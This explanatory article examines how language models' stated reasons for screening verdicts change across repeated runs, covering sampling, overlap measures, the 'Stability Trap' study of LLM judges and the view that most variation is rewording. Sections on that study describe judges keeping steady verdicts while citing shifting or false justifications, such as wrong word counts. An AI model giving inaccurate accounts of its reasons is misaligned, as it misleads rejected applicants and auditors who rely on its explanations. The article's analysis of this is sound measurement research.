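# How a language model's stated reasons change when the same screening case is sampled repeatedly

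## Asking a model about the same case many times

Organisations use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to screen cases such as job applications, loan files and posts that may break a platform's rules. The model receives the case with an instruction and returns a verdict, such as reject, approve or remove. It usually also returns a rationale, a passage that justifies the verdict on one or more grounds. Each distinct ground counts as one cited reason, however the model phrases it.

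A model given the same file and instruction twice may well return the same verdict with a different rationale. How much this matters depends on whether the reason itself has changed or only its wording. A rejected applicant who is told that she lacks a degree might enrol on a course, but a second run might have told her instead that she changes jobs too often. If the second run had only reworded the point about the degree, she would have lost nothing by not seeing it.

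Older explanation software can also give different reasons for the same decision when it is rerun. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a statistical model's prediction. SHAP relies on random sampling to keep the computation manageable. In the paper's opening example, a credit classifier denies a loan, and one run of SHAP ranks credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same classifier, applicant and denial, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest. A language model's randomness comes from generating the text itself, but much of the same method can be used to study it.

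### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, draws one token according to those probabilities. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. The paper's toy example is a customer-service program with four possible next tokens after a refund request: about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking a question and 2% for denying the request. Over many runs, the program would do something other than look up the order more than a third of the time.

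Temperature controls how often the decoder picks less probable tokens. The decoder divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In the toy case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability from 64% to 87%, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces that probability to 45%. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the top token instead of sampling.

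Each token affects all those after it, so a small early difference can grow. Suppose a rationale opens with "The candidate has no", and the model gives similar probabilities to "degree" and "cloud". The rest of the sentence has to fit whichever word the decoder draws, and the next sentence will probably raise a different weakness, since the text has already covered this one. That one draw has changed a stated reason, but the verdict can stay the same. If "reject" has a probability of 99% on this file, five runs will all reject it about 95% of the time. If four first reasons are equally likely, however, two runs will give the same one only a quarter of the time. Sampling alone therefore produces steady verdicts with shifting reasons whenever a model strongly favours one verdict and has several ways to defend it.

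The order in which a model gives its decision and its reasons matters. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how risky a user's prompt was, and had them give the decision before the reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had models judge whether texts written for human-resources departments followed their instructions. There the justification came before the yes-or-no answer, so a change in the reasons could change the verdict. Reasoning models make this difference less clear because they write a long chain of thought before giving either part.

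Outputs from commercial model services still vary at temperature zero, even though that setting removes the random draw, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the total, and a service that processes many requests together picks the order to suit the size of the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured the effect on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*. They ran each text twice alone and then once in a batch of 32. The two solo runs agreed at all 32,640 steps. Batching changed the top token at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps overall.

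Even a flip rate of 0.19% matters, because a long answer has hundreds of steps and a single flip can change the rest of it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used a coarser number format, which makes flips more common. Before applying the training they propose as a remedy, they found that 53.8% of answers to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between solo and batched runs. Repeated runs at temperature zero measure only which way near ties fall when the computation changes slightly, while runs at a higher temperature draw on the model's whole range of likely answers. Finding few changes of reason at temperature zero therefore doesn't show that the model's likely answers contain few different reasons.

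Experimenters cannot always choose the sampling temperature. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, and Anthropic had already disallowed non-default temperatures on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Researchers can still ask such models the same question repeatedly, but they must use the company's sampling settings.

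### The repeated-run experiment

In the basic experiment, a researcher submits the same case and prompt n times, starting a fresh conversation each time so that no earlier answer can influence a later one. Each answer is one run. She records the verdicts and sets aside the runs that depart from the most common one. A rationale for approval naturally cites different reasons from a rationale for rejection, so keeping those runs would count a change of verdict again as a change of reason. She still reports how many runs she set aside. For each remaining run, she lists the reasons cited, merging paraphrases, and then compares the lists across runs.

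Published studies differ considerably in how many runs they use. In *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (2026) gave 360 network traffic records to four open-source models, 30 times each, and scored decisions and explanations separately. Shergadwala used groups of 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30 runs, 90 in all for each text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé.

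Verdict agreement is the share of runs on one case that return the most common verdict. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a paper on moral judgments about health care, calls this modal-response frequency. With ten trials per condition and 19 model configurations, the median was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The paper compares this with chance levels of 20% for questions with five possible answers and 14% for those with seven. These chance levels are too low, because ten random picks among five answers split evenly only about 1% of the time, and any other split puts the most common answer above 20%. Likewise, a chance level of 50% would be too low for five runs with a yes-or-no verdict, since agreement is always at least 60%.

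An invented case shows the other measures at work. A model receives one résumé five times and returns the following.

| Run | Verdict | Cited reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | no degree, short tenure |
| 2 | reject | no degree, no cloud experience |
| 3 | reject | short tenure, no cloud experience |
| 4 | reject | no degree, short tenure |
| 5 | reject | no degree, employment gap |

Verdict agreement is 100%, but five runs are too few to rule out an occasional approval. A reason's citation rate is the share of runs in which it appears. "No degree" appears in four of the five runs, so its rate is 0.8. The rate is 0.6 for short tenure, 0.4 for no cloud experience and 0.2 for an employment gap.

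Reason overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of reasons two runs share divided by the number of distinct reasons across both. Runs 1 and 2 share one reason out of three, so their overlap is 1/3. Five runs make ten pairs. Runs 1 and 4 match completely and score 1, runs 3 and 5 have no reasons in common and score 0, and the other eight pairs score 1/3 each. The mean is (1 + 8/3 + 0)/10, or 0.367. These ten pairs provide less evidence than ten independent pairs would, because each run appears in four of them. Hwang and colleagues also use five runs and ten pairs, and they give the same caution about their results.

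The dominant-reason share is the percentage of runs that fall in the largest group of matching rationales. Here that group consists of runs 1 and 4, so the share is 40%. Shergadwala uses software that extracts the core of each justification (a number, a quotation or a stripped-down assertion), converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups those that lie very close to each other. The measure is strict, because a run that keeps one of its two reasons and swaps the other is left out of the group, just like a run that changes both.

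Embedding similarity compares reasons without anyone having to code them. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, with a maximum of 1. For *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers had DeepSeek answer 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity across the 28 pairs of runs was 0.664. It was 0.750 for questions that asked for a description, such as which data the study used, and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification.

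So justifications vary more than descriptions, at least for that model and that task. But the score doesn't show whether DeepSeek gave different reasons or worded the same reasons differently, a distinction that matters greatly to a rejected applicant. Averages can also hide the worst cases. Turner and colleagues measured how far each explanation was from the average embedding, and found that instability often appeared as isolated outlier runs on particular records, without a general decline.

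### How much overlap chance would give

The example model's overlap of 0.367 is slightly lower than would be expected from a program that ignores the résumé and picks two of the four reasons at random. There are six possible pairs of reasons. Whatever pair the program picks in one run, the next run picks the same pair with probability 1/6 (overlap 1), a pair with one reason in common with probability 4/6 (overlap 1/3), and the other two reasons with probability 1/6 (overlap 0). The program's expected overlap is therefore 1/6 + 4/6 × 1/3, or 0.389.

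Five runs are too few to establish a difference of 0.02 in either direction. Even the rate of 0.8 for "no degree" is weak evidence that the model favours that reason. If the model chose reasons at random, it would cite any given reason half the time, and would cite it in at least four runs out of five about 19% of the time. In their method for SHAP, Hwang and colleagues compare each measured disagreement with what randomly perturbed rankings would produce, because a raw distance is hard to interpret without such a reference.

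Both the overlap and its chance baseline depend on how finely the coder divides the reasons, so a raw overlap is nearly meaningless without its coding scheme and baseline. If the coder treats short tenure and employment gap as one reason, an unsteady work history, then runs 1, 4 and 5 match. The mean overlap rises to 0.533 and the dominant-reason share to 60%, which makes the model look much steadier. But choosing two of the three reasons at random gives an overlap of 0.556, so the model is still 0.022 below chance, the same as before.

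The expected overlap also depends on how many defensible grounds for rejection the résumé contains. Suppose it contains ten, and the five runs cited only four of them. If each run picked two of the ten at random, the expected overlap would be only 0.141. The observed 0.367 would then suggest that the model is much more likely to cite some grounds than others.

A set of runs shows only the reasons the model cited in them, so it can miss rare ones. A reason with citation rate q appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.2, that probability is 0.67 with five runs and 0.89 with ten, and it takes 14 runs to pass 0.95. A reason cited in one run in twenty needs 59 runs to pass the same threshold. Thirty runs, the number that Turner and colleagues used, would catch a one-in-ten reason about 96% of the time. In the example, the employment gap appeared in a single run,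 and a repeat of the whole experiment could easily miss it or find a fifth reason in its place. Small studies will tend to underestimate the variety of a model's reasons, and a baseline computed from only the observed reasons will be too high.

### Wording, selection and false claims

Sometimes only the wording of a reason changes between runs. "No degree" and "the applicant has not completed a university education" are the same reason, and a researcher who counts them as two will overstate the instability. Rephrasing may lower embedding similarity, but reason overlap stays at 1 if the coder merges the paraphrases properly. A fixed-list prompt makes the model choose its reasons from a supplied list of names, so the coder doesn't have to merge paraphrases. Pawar and colleagues used one so that the same factor would have the same name in every run. However, a model given this prompt can't cite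 a reason that isn't on the list.

In other cases the model cites different reasons from one sample to the next, and all of them are true of the file. The invented applicant may have no degree, short tenure, no cloud experience and a gap between jobs, and a rationale with room for two reasons has to omit the other two. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that several explanations can be valid in ambiguous or subjective tasks, and that no single reference explanation should serve as the standard. Reason overlap falls when the cited reasons change, and it should, because an applicant who reads one rationale learns only part of the case against her, but lower overlap doesn't show that any of the rationales is wrong.

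A rationale can also be wrong about the file. If the résumé shows continuous employment, the gap cited in run 5 is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that an explanation can convince a lay reader even when an expert would recognise hallucinated content in it. None of the measures above would reveal this error. Reason overlap treats the false gap the same way as a true reason that the other runs left out, and if all five runs had cited only that gap, every score would have been perfect. To find false claims, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that checks text against stated criteria) has to compare each cited reason with the file.

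A reason can be true and consistent across runs without being the one that led to the verdict. Pawar and colleagues point out that a model may repeatedly return the same ranking of factors while its output depends more strongly on others. Repeated runs show which reasons a model tends to cite, but to learn what its verdict depends on, a researcher has to change the file and see whether the verdict changes.

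Interpretations of the variation differ mainly over which kind of change is most common. One view, based on Shergadwala's experiments, is that the reasons change even when the verdict stays the same, so consistent verdicts give false confidence in the reasons behind them. A less worrying interpretation, supported mainly by Pawar and colleagues' comparison of free wording and fixed lists, is that most of the change is in the wording and disappears once paraphrases are counted as the same reason. If a reasoning model defines a distribution over many possible chains of thought for the same prompt, as Macar and colleagues argue, each answer may give only some of several available reasons.

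## The view that steady verdicts hide unstable reasons

Shergadwala, a researcher at the human-resources software company Workday, found that models run repeatedly on the same case almost never changed their yes-or-no answers, but on some questions the most common justification covered less than a third of the runs. Shergadwala calls this pattern the Stability Trap. Even if a model rejects the same applicant in ten runs out of ten, an auditor can't safely conclude that its stated reasons are equally dependable.

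The worry is mainly about oversight. When a model flips between yes and no, people notice and check its work. If it always answers yes but invents a different fact each time, it draws no such attention, and an auditor who reads a single record has no sign that anything is wrong. Shergadwala considers this worse than a judge that visibly wavers. The same worry arises in lending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of the prose that language models write to explain credit scores, notes that declined applicants in most jurisdictions have a right to be told why, and that regulators care whether the stated reason is the real one.

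### Ninety checks of every text

The experiment used two writing tasks: turning a manager's notes into a performance review, and turning an employee's work history, skills and goals into a "career vision statement". Gemini 3 Pro generated 80 fictional employee profiles, 50 for the reviews and 30 for the statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B then each wrote one text per profile, for a total of 320 texts.

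The same four models served as judges, each assessing all 320 texts, including its own, at temperature zero. Each judge received the original writing instructions, the finished text and a list of yes-or-no questions. For each question, it gave a brief justification and then its answer. Each task had eight objective questions, such as whether the review was at most 200 words long, and seven subjective ones, such as whether its tone was constructive. Each judge assessed every text 90 times, in five batches of 5 to 30 runs, for a total of 28,800 assessments per judge and 115,200 overall.

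Shergadwala measured the justifications with the dominant-reason share, which the paper calls reasoning stability. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program reduces each justification to a short "fingerprint". For word limits it keeps only the main number, so "The text contains 155 words" becomes "155". For most questions about required wording, it keeps whatever the judge put in quotation marks. For the rest, including all 14 subjective questions, it keeps the whole assertion without punctuation or common words such as "the".
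2. An embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts each fingerprint into a list of 384 numbers.
3. A clustering method called DBSCAN links fingerprints whose embedding similarity is at least 0.95. Fingerprints that connect through a series of links belong to the same cluster.
4. The program divides the size of the largest cluster by the number of runs.

The program repeats the calculation for every question, text and judge, and the paper reports averages over the 16 judge-writer pairs.

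With a share of 35%, the rate at which two runs match can be much lower. If the other 65% of runs all differ from one another, two runs picked at random match only about 12% of the time (0.35 squared). No matter how the other runs divide, the match rate can't be much above 35%.

### Which reasons changed

Average verdict agreement on the reviews was 99.88% for objective questions and 99.98% for subjective ones. On the career statements it was 99.30% for objective questions and 99.99% for subjective ones. The reasons varied much more, as this selection of questions shows. All figures pool the 90 runs.

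| Question | Fingerprint | Verdict agreement | Dominant-reason share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the review at most 200 words? | number | 99.57% | 19.4% |
| Is the statement at most 500 words? | number | 99.99% | 29.8% |
| Does the statement feel action-oriented? | assertion | 100% | 35.2% |
| Does the review encourage improvement? | assertion | 99.88% | 40.1% |
| Does the review have exactly the two required fields? | assertion | 100% | 71.9% |
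| Does the headline work as a slogan? | assertion | 99.95% | 83.3% |
| Does the statement quote a career goal exactly? | quotation | 97.61% | 96.4% |
| Does the growth section open with the required phrase? | quotation | 99.77% | 99.2% |

Seven questions were about whether a text contained specific items from the employee's profile. The share was above 92% on six of them and 88% on the other. It ranged from 35% to 83% on the 14 subjective questions and was below 50% on five of those.

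Verdict agreement was a poor predictor of which reasons would change. The career-goal question had the least steady verdicts of all 30, but its reasons were among the steadiest. An auditor who used verdict agreement to decide which justifications to check would have started with that question. Twelve of the 14 subjective questions had perfect verdict agreement, including the one about feeling action-oriented, where barely a third of the justifications fell in the largest cluster.

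The word counts are the strongest evidence for this view. A judge might write 185 in one run and 192 in another, and a single text can't have both lengths under one counting rule. The correct count can't appear more often than the most common count, so if the extracted numbers really are word counts, on average at least four in five justifications for the 200-word limit gave a wrong count. Rewording can't account for these errors. Still, all these judges gave essentially the same reason for their answer, that the review was within the limit, and differed in the count they cited to support it. When a rejected applicant is told about her missing degree in one run and her short tenure in the next, the reason itself has changed.

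### Shergadwala's explanation of the differences

Shergadwala attributes the pattern to how much evidence a judge could cite and to the difficulty models have counting words. A required phrase is either in the text or not, so every run that cites it cites the same words. But many words could show that a statement is action-oriented, so a judge might quote "transform" in one run and "lead" in the next. Reasons about word count can also vary, because a model reads tokens and has no direct way to count words.

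The other possible factor is that judges switch between kinds of justification. A judge asked whether a review has exactly the two required fields can name the fields or state that all the required fields are present. The paper suggests that this is why this easy question had a share of only 72%. When judges were asked whether the career statement was correctly formatted as a whole, they may have settled on a general confirmation, and the share was 95%. The paper offers both explanations as conjectures, and the experiment doesn't vary either factor separately.

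The scoring method could produce some of the same pattern. A quotation fingerprint keeps only the quoted text, so two justifications that quote the same phrase match however differently they are worded. An assertion fingerprint keeps the wording. No question with quotation fingerprints scored below 74%, while those with assertion fingerprints scored as low as 35%. Part of the gap between finding a phrase and judging a tone may therefore come from how much text the program compared. Scoring both types of question with the same fingerprint would have helped separate the two effects.

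The paper recommends using ordinary code for countable rules and reserving language models for tone and meaning. The word counts support the first recommendation. The second is harder to reconcile with the results, as is the conclusion's claim that reasoning on subjective style questions is robust, because only four of the 14 subjective questions had a share above 70%.

### From one decision to one account

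Supporters of this view can also argue that if a model gives different reasons for the same verdict on the same file, at most one of its rationales is complete and accurate. Suppose it rejects a file twice, citing the lack of a degree the first time and short tenure the second. Since the model, the file and the verdict were the same, the reasoning behind the verdict was presumably the same too. A complete and accurate account of that reasoning would therefore include the same reasons both times.

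The main question is whether equal verdicts imply equal reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified this as an assumption behind many tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how a model reached its prediction. One version says that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Another says that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under the second version, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. Repeated runs are the extreme case, because the inputs are identical.

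The argument works well for SHAP, the feature-scoring method that Hwang and colleagues studied. A fixed classifier performs the same calculation each time it scores a loan applicant. Once the analyst has specified how to fill in missing features, only one set of SHAP values is correct, so two runs that disagree can't both be exact. Hwang's team found that SHAP explanations differed between runs even where the classifier was highly confident in its prediction.

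Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for language models. The same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, and they want evaluators to stop treating a single run as definitive. Matching verdicts are also weak evidence of matching reasoning when only two verdicts are possible. A rule that rejects everyone without a degree and a rule that rejects everyone with short tenure would both reject an applicant with no degree and short tenure. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, that models with equivalent predictions often relied on different features, mainly when they were different types of model. However, it compared separately trained models, not repeated runs of one model.

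Whether a model reasons the same way in two runs depends partly on whether it gives its verdict or its reasons first. If it gives the verdict first, with no chain of thought before it, it computes the verdict from the same prompt and internal settings every time, so the calculation is identical apart from tiny rounding differences. The argument then succeeds, and rationales that cite different reasons can't all be full accounts of that calculation.

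In the Stability Trap experiment, the justification came before the verdict, so the reasoning may have differed between runs. Each justification could accurately describe its own run and still disagree with the next one. There is some evidence that writing an explanation first affects the answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges generally became less consistent when told to skip the explanation, although a few of the strongest models held steady or improved on hard comparisons. The argument that one decision should have one account is therefore weakest for the Stability Trap experiment, which is this view's main evidence.

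The word "complete" also limits what the argument can prove. If the model gave weight to both the missing degree and the short tenure, a rationale that cites only one of them is accurate but incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg call it unproductive to keep disproving explanation methods by counterexample, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and a counterexample will always exist. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that no simplified explanation model can stay faithful on every possible mix of cases. By that standard, even a model that cited the missing degree in every run would not have given a complete account. Changing reasons prove that at least one of them is false only when they contradict each other, as two different word counts do.

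People also change their reasons without changing their answers. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators decided whether a statement followed from a written description, and later whether it followed from an image. Researchers compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person. In 234 pairs neither the answer nor the rationale changed, and in 157 only the rationale changed. Because the evidence changed from text to image, and the researchers had picked cases where the pattern of disagreement shifted, these numbers can't serve as a human baseline for repeated runs.

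### How much of the change is paraphrase

The similarity threshold of 0.95 suits numbers better than prose, but the program also used it to decide whether two sentences about tone gave the same reason. Shergadwala set it that high because the embeddings of "155" and "156" are so close that a looser threshold would have merged them. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in 13 widely used embedding models, which generally struggled to capture numerical details in financial text. The program could have checked whether two numbers were equal instead of comparing their embeddings.

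A judge might write "The tone is upbeat and motivating" in one run and "Uses inspiring language throughout" in another. Most readers would call these the same reason. After the program removes the common words, the fingerprints share no words, and their similarity could easily be below 0.95.

Measurements from other studies suggest that this happens often. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), two language models reworded mathematical statements, and the similarity to the originals was mostly between 0.62 and 0.78. Paraphrases of longer texts score higher. In *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), hand-checked paraphrases of paragraphs typically scored above 0.9. Some of those would still miss the threshold, and the judges' justifications were brief. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026), a study of when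 a system can reuse a stored answer, used the same embedding model with thresholds equivalent to about 0.60, 0.75 and 0.88. Reusing an answer tolerates looser matches, so these figures don't show what the right threshold for reasons would be.

Lowering the threshold would cause the opposite error. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared similarity scores with human ratings for six embedding models, including the one in the Stability Trap study. With that model, only 64% of sentence pairs scoring at least 0.8 also had a human rating of at least 0.8 out of 1, so a threshold of 0.8 would have merged some reasons that people consider different. Another method is to test whether each of two texts implies the other. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a test of this kind came closer to human groupings than DBSCAN on embeddings did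 when the answers had more than one meaning.

Shergadwala gives examples of judges citing different evidence but doesn't count them, and reports no comparison between the clusters and human groupings. Asking the judges to choose from a fixed list of reasons would have avoided most of the paraphrase problem. Without such a list, a share of 35% on a subjective question could reflect many different reasons, one reason worded many ways, or a mix of both.

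The score also depends on the number of runs, and small batches make reasons look steadier than they are. If a rationale that matches no other counts as a cluster of one, the share can't fall below 1/n for n runs, which is 20% for five runs and about 1% for 90. A judge that picks at random from ten equally likely word counts would have an expected share of about 36% with five runs and about 15% with 90. The actual figures for the 200-word limit fell from 33% with five runs to 19% with 90. The pooled figures largely avoid this problem, but the paper gives no chance baseline for them, even though it corrects verdict agreement for chance.

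For some questions the share rose with more runs, which suggests a problem with the clustering. On whether a review was valid JSON, a standard data format, the five batches gave shares between 69% and 80%, with a size-weighted average of 77%. Pooling the batches could not have raised the share above that average if the grouping rule had stayed the same, yet the pooled figure was 88%. The most likely cause is that DBSCAN joins clusters through intermediate texts. Two justifications too different to link directly can end up in the same cluster if a third lies between them, and 90 runs contain more such intermediates than five. So the score can also make reasons look steadier than the strict threshold suggests, and the pooled figures for prose contain errors in both directions.

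### Easy questions and missing results by judge

Near-perfect verdict agreement is less impressive when most answers are obviously yes. The writing models had been given the rules that the judges later checked, and the paper mentions high pass rates. A judge that answered yes at random 99.5% of the time would give the same verdict in about 99% of pairs of runs. Raw agreement was 99.8% on whether the headline described the future with an active verb, but Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected from how often each answer occurs, was only 0.52. Shergadwala calls the low kappa a statistical artefact of lopsided answers and prefers another measure, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. That is a fair reason not to call the judge erratic, but lopsided answers also leave few close cases in which a verdict could have changed.

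With a 500-word limit, for example, a judge can miscount a 350-word statement by a hundred words in either direction and still correctly answer that it is under the limit. Differences between counts would change the verdict only if the statement's length were close to the limit.

Model judges change their verdicts more often when the choice is harder. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two answers to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero, and its verdict varied on 10 of the prompts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that when a comparison between two closely matched models was rerun identically, 21.2% of outcomes on individual prompts changed. In close cases like these, the verdicts would hide unstable reasons less well, because repeated runs would show the verdicts changing too.

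The results don't show which of the four judges had unstable reasons. The paper doesn't report the dominant-reason share for each judge, and its appendix tables cover only verdicts, averaged over all 16 pairings. An average share of 35% could mean that all four judges were at 35%, or that three were at 15% and the fourth at 95%. An organisation choosing a model would need the figure for each judge.

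The only result reported by model size is hard to reconcile with the tables. According to the text, agreement for the small model (8 billion parameters) dropped to 88.6% on whether a review's first sentence gave the employee's name and the review period. In the appendix, average agreement on that question is 99.70%. Even if only one of the 16 pairings had been at 88.6% and the other 15 at 100%, the average would have been 99.29%, lower than the one reported. Either the 88.6% describes a narrower set of texts or one of the numbers is wrong.

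All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, and Shergadwala acknowledges that a different prompt could change the scores. The task also differs from screening. The judges checked whether AI-written text followed instructions, and many questions had only one natural reason to answer yes, such as the presence of a required phrase. When a recruiter's model rejects a résumé, there are usually several reasons it could give that are all true of the applicant, and the experiment included no such decisions.

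## The view that most of the change is in the wording

On this view, text-based measures greatly overstate how much a model's reasons change, because most of the change they count is rewording. For example, the strict clustering threshold in Shergadwala's experiments may have split many paraphrases about tone into separate groups.

A model's wording varies even when its answer stays the same. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) sampled five rationales for the answer a model had selected on each multiple-choice question. They measured variation as 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many of a text's short word sequences reappear in the others, so five identical rationales would score 0. Three small instruction-tuned models averaged between 0.598 and 0.773 across three sets of questions, including one on grade-school science, where a correct answer seldom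 has several competing reasons. These scores show that the text varies considerably, but they don't distinguish a new phrase from a new reason.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, compared the meaning of explanations as well as their wording. They gave four open models 500 pairs of sentences, asked for every distinct explanation of why the first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the second, and told them not to repeat a point. Explanations from the same model had an average embedding similarity of 0.533 to 0.611, compared with 0.529 for explanations written by people. Three of the four models also reused fewer three-word sequences than people did, so they varied their words more and their meaning slightly less, though the difference in meaning is tiny for one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B. Each model listed its explanations in a single answer, so it could avoid phrases it had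 already used, which a model sampled in separate runs can't do.

### Free answers and fixed lists

The main evidence for this view comes from Pawar and colleagues, who tested 13 ways of asking models for their reasons before running their main experiment. They used two tasks. In one, the model read an invented client profile with 18 fields, such as age, annual income and financial goals, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, the model rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky segments from eight categories, such as profanity and social engineering. In both tasks, the model had to rank the three factors that most influenced its answer.

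Twelve of the prompts let the model name the factors in its own words. The thirteenth supplied the 18 field names or the eight risk categories and told the model to use nothing else. The researchers compared this fixed-list prompt with a free-text prompt that matched it in other respects. They sent the same input again and measured the fraction of the three ranked positions where the text had changed, which they call positional instability.

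| Task | Instability, own words | Instability, fixed list | Positions changed out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommendation | 0.929 | 0.235 | 2.8, falling to 0.7 |
| Prompt-risk monitoring | 0.858 | 0.240 | 2.6, falling to 0.7 |

With the names fixed, about three quarters of the measured change disappeared, and fewer than one position in three changed on average. An auditor who compared the free-text answers word for word would have concluded that nearly every reason changed on every repeat.

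The change that remained was also well below chance. A model that picked three of the 18 client fields at random would put a different name in a given position 17 times out of 18, an instability of 0.944. For the risk task, a fairer comparison is a model picking at random from the categories in the prompt. Its instability would be 0.667 with three categories and 0.75 with four, about three times the measured figure.

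Even different models mostly cited the same client fields when they had to use the same names for them. The average overlap between two models was 0.676 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking three fields at random would give between 0.11 and 0.17, depending on how the score treats fields that only one model cites. Given this agreement between models, it would be surprising if repeated runs of one model agreed much less.

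These results come from a setting that favours stability. Pawar and colleagues report temperature zero for their eight models and mention no other setting for the comparison of prompts. They also don't name the models in that comparison or say how many repeats they ran.

### What else a fixed list changes

The experiment can't establish that wording caused three quarters of the change, because nobody sorted the free-text answers into reasons. Exact matching would give a score near 0.93 whether a model kept rewording the same three reasons or named three new ones each time. The free-text score for the advisor task is so close to its ceiling that it provides almost no information about the reasons. The steady answers were the fixed-list ones, which came from a different prompt.

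A list also limits which reasons the model can cite. A model writing freely might recommend an advisor for her work with business owners in one run and for her way of explaining things in the next. The list contains only facts about the client, so it could include neither reason as stated. A single list item can also cover several reasons. For example, "Other considerations" was a free-text field in the client's profile, so two answers that cite it may refer to different remarks.

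The risk task left even less room for change. A prompt with three risky segments contains only three categories, so a model that cites only categories in the prompt has to name all three every time. Its reasons can't change, although their order can. When four categories are present, any two answers that each name three of them share at least two reasons. Some of the stability therefore comes from the design of the prompts.

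Positional instability errs in the other direction because it counts changes of order. If two reasons swap places, two positions change although the model cited the same three reasons. If a new reason enters at the top and pushes the others down, all three positions change although two of the old reasons remain. An average of 0.7 changed positions could therefore come from quite different behaviour. If 35% of repeats swapped two reasons and the rest matched exactly, reason overlap would be 1. If 70% of repeats replaced one reason with a new one and the rest matched exactly, average overlap would be about 0.65.

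If every answer contains three different reasons, the average overlap must lie between those two values. This supports the wording view in the advisor task, since even 0.65 is far above the 0.11 that random picks would produce. Some of the remaining change may have come with a change of verdict, because the comparison doesn't exclude repeats in which the model recommended a different advisor.

There is also evidence that restricting the form of an answer can change its content. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, both in plain chat and with an instruction to reply in JSON, at a requested temperature of 1. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. The JSON instruction significantly shifted the answers in 76 of the 144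 cases where a model had a stable and unusual favourite in chat.

However, variation within each model barely changed, with the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples going from 0.42 to 0.39. Parikh studied only single words and a formatting request, so the result applies only loosely to rationales. But if a format can replace one stable answer with another, a model that always picks "age" from a list may not cite age at all when it answers in its own words.

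### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Evidence from content moderation, where rationales hardly changed, also supports the wording view. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied whether AI systems can recognise reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. They used 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs. Five of the systems could write rationales: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The prompt asked for a verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory", then a category for the context, then brief reasoning.

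Each system judged every post three times, and Chance and Chang compared its rationales using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity with a maximum of 1. All five systems scored above 0.95. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat had perfect similarity for all three slurs, while GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation varied slightly. A second prompt, which defined the two verdicts, lowered the scores by 0.003 for GPT-4o and 0.013 for Omni-Moderation. The paper doesn't report more exact scores for repeated runs than these, or the sampling temperature.

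Perfect similarity across 300 posts is more stability than the wording view needs, since even the wording stayed the same, but it suggests that the decoder ran at temperature zero or with a fixed random seed. At temperature zero the decoder doesn't sample, and a fixed seed makes it repeat the same draws, so either setting would produce identical text. If the decoder had sampled with fresh draws, and the top token had a probability of 99% at every step, two runs would agree at about 98% of steps and produce the same 50-token rationale only about 37% of the time.

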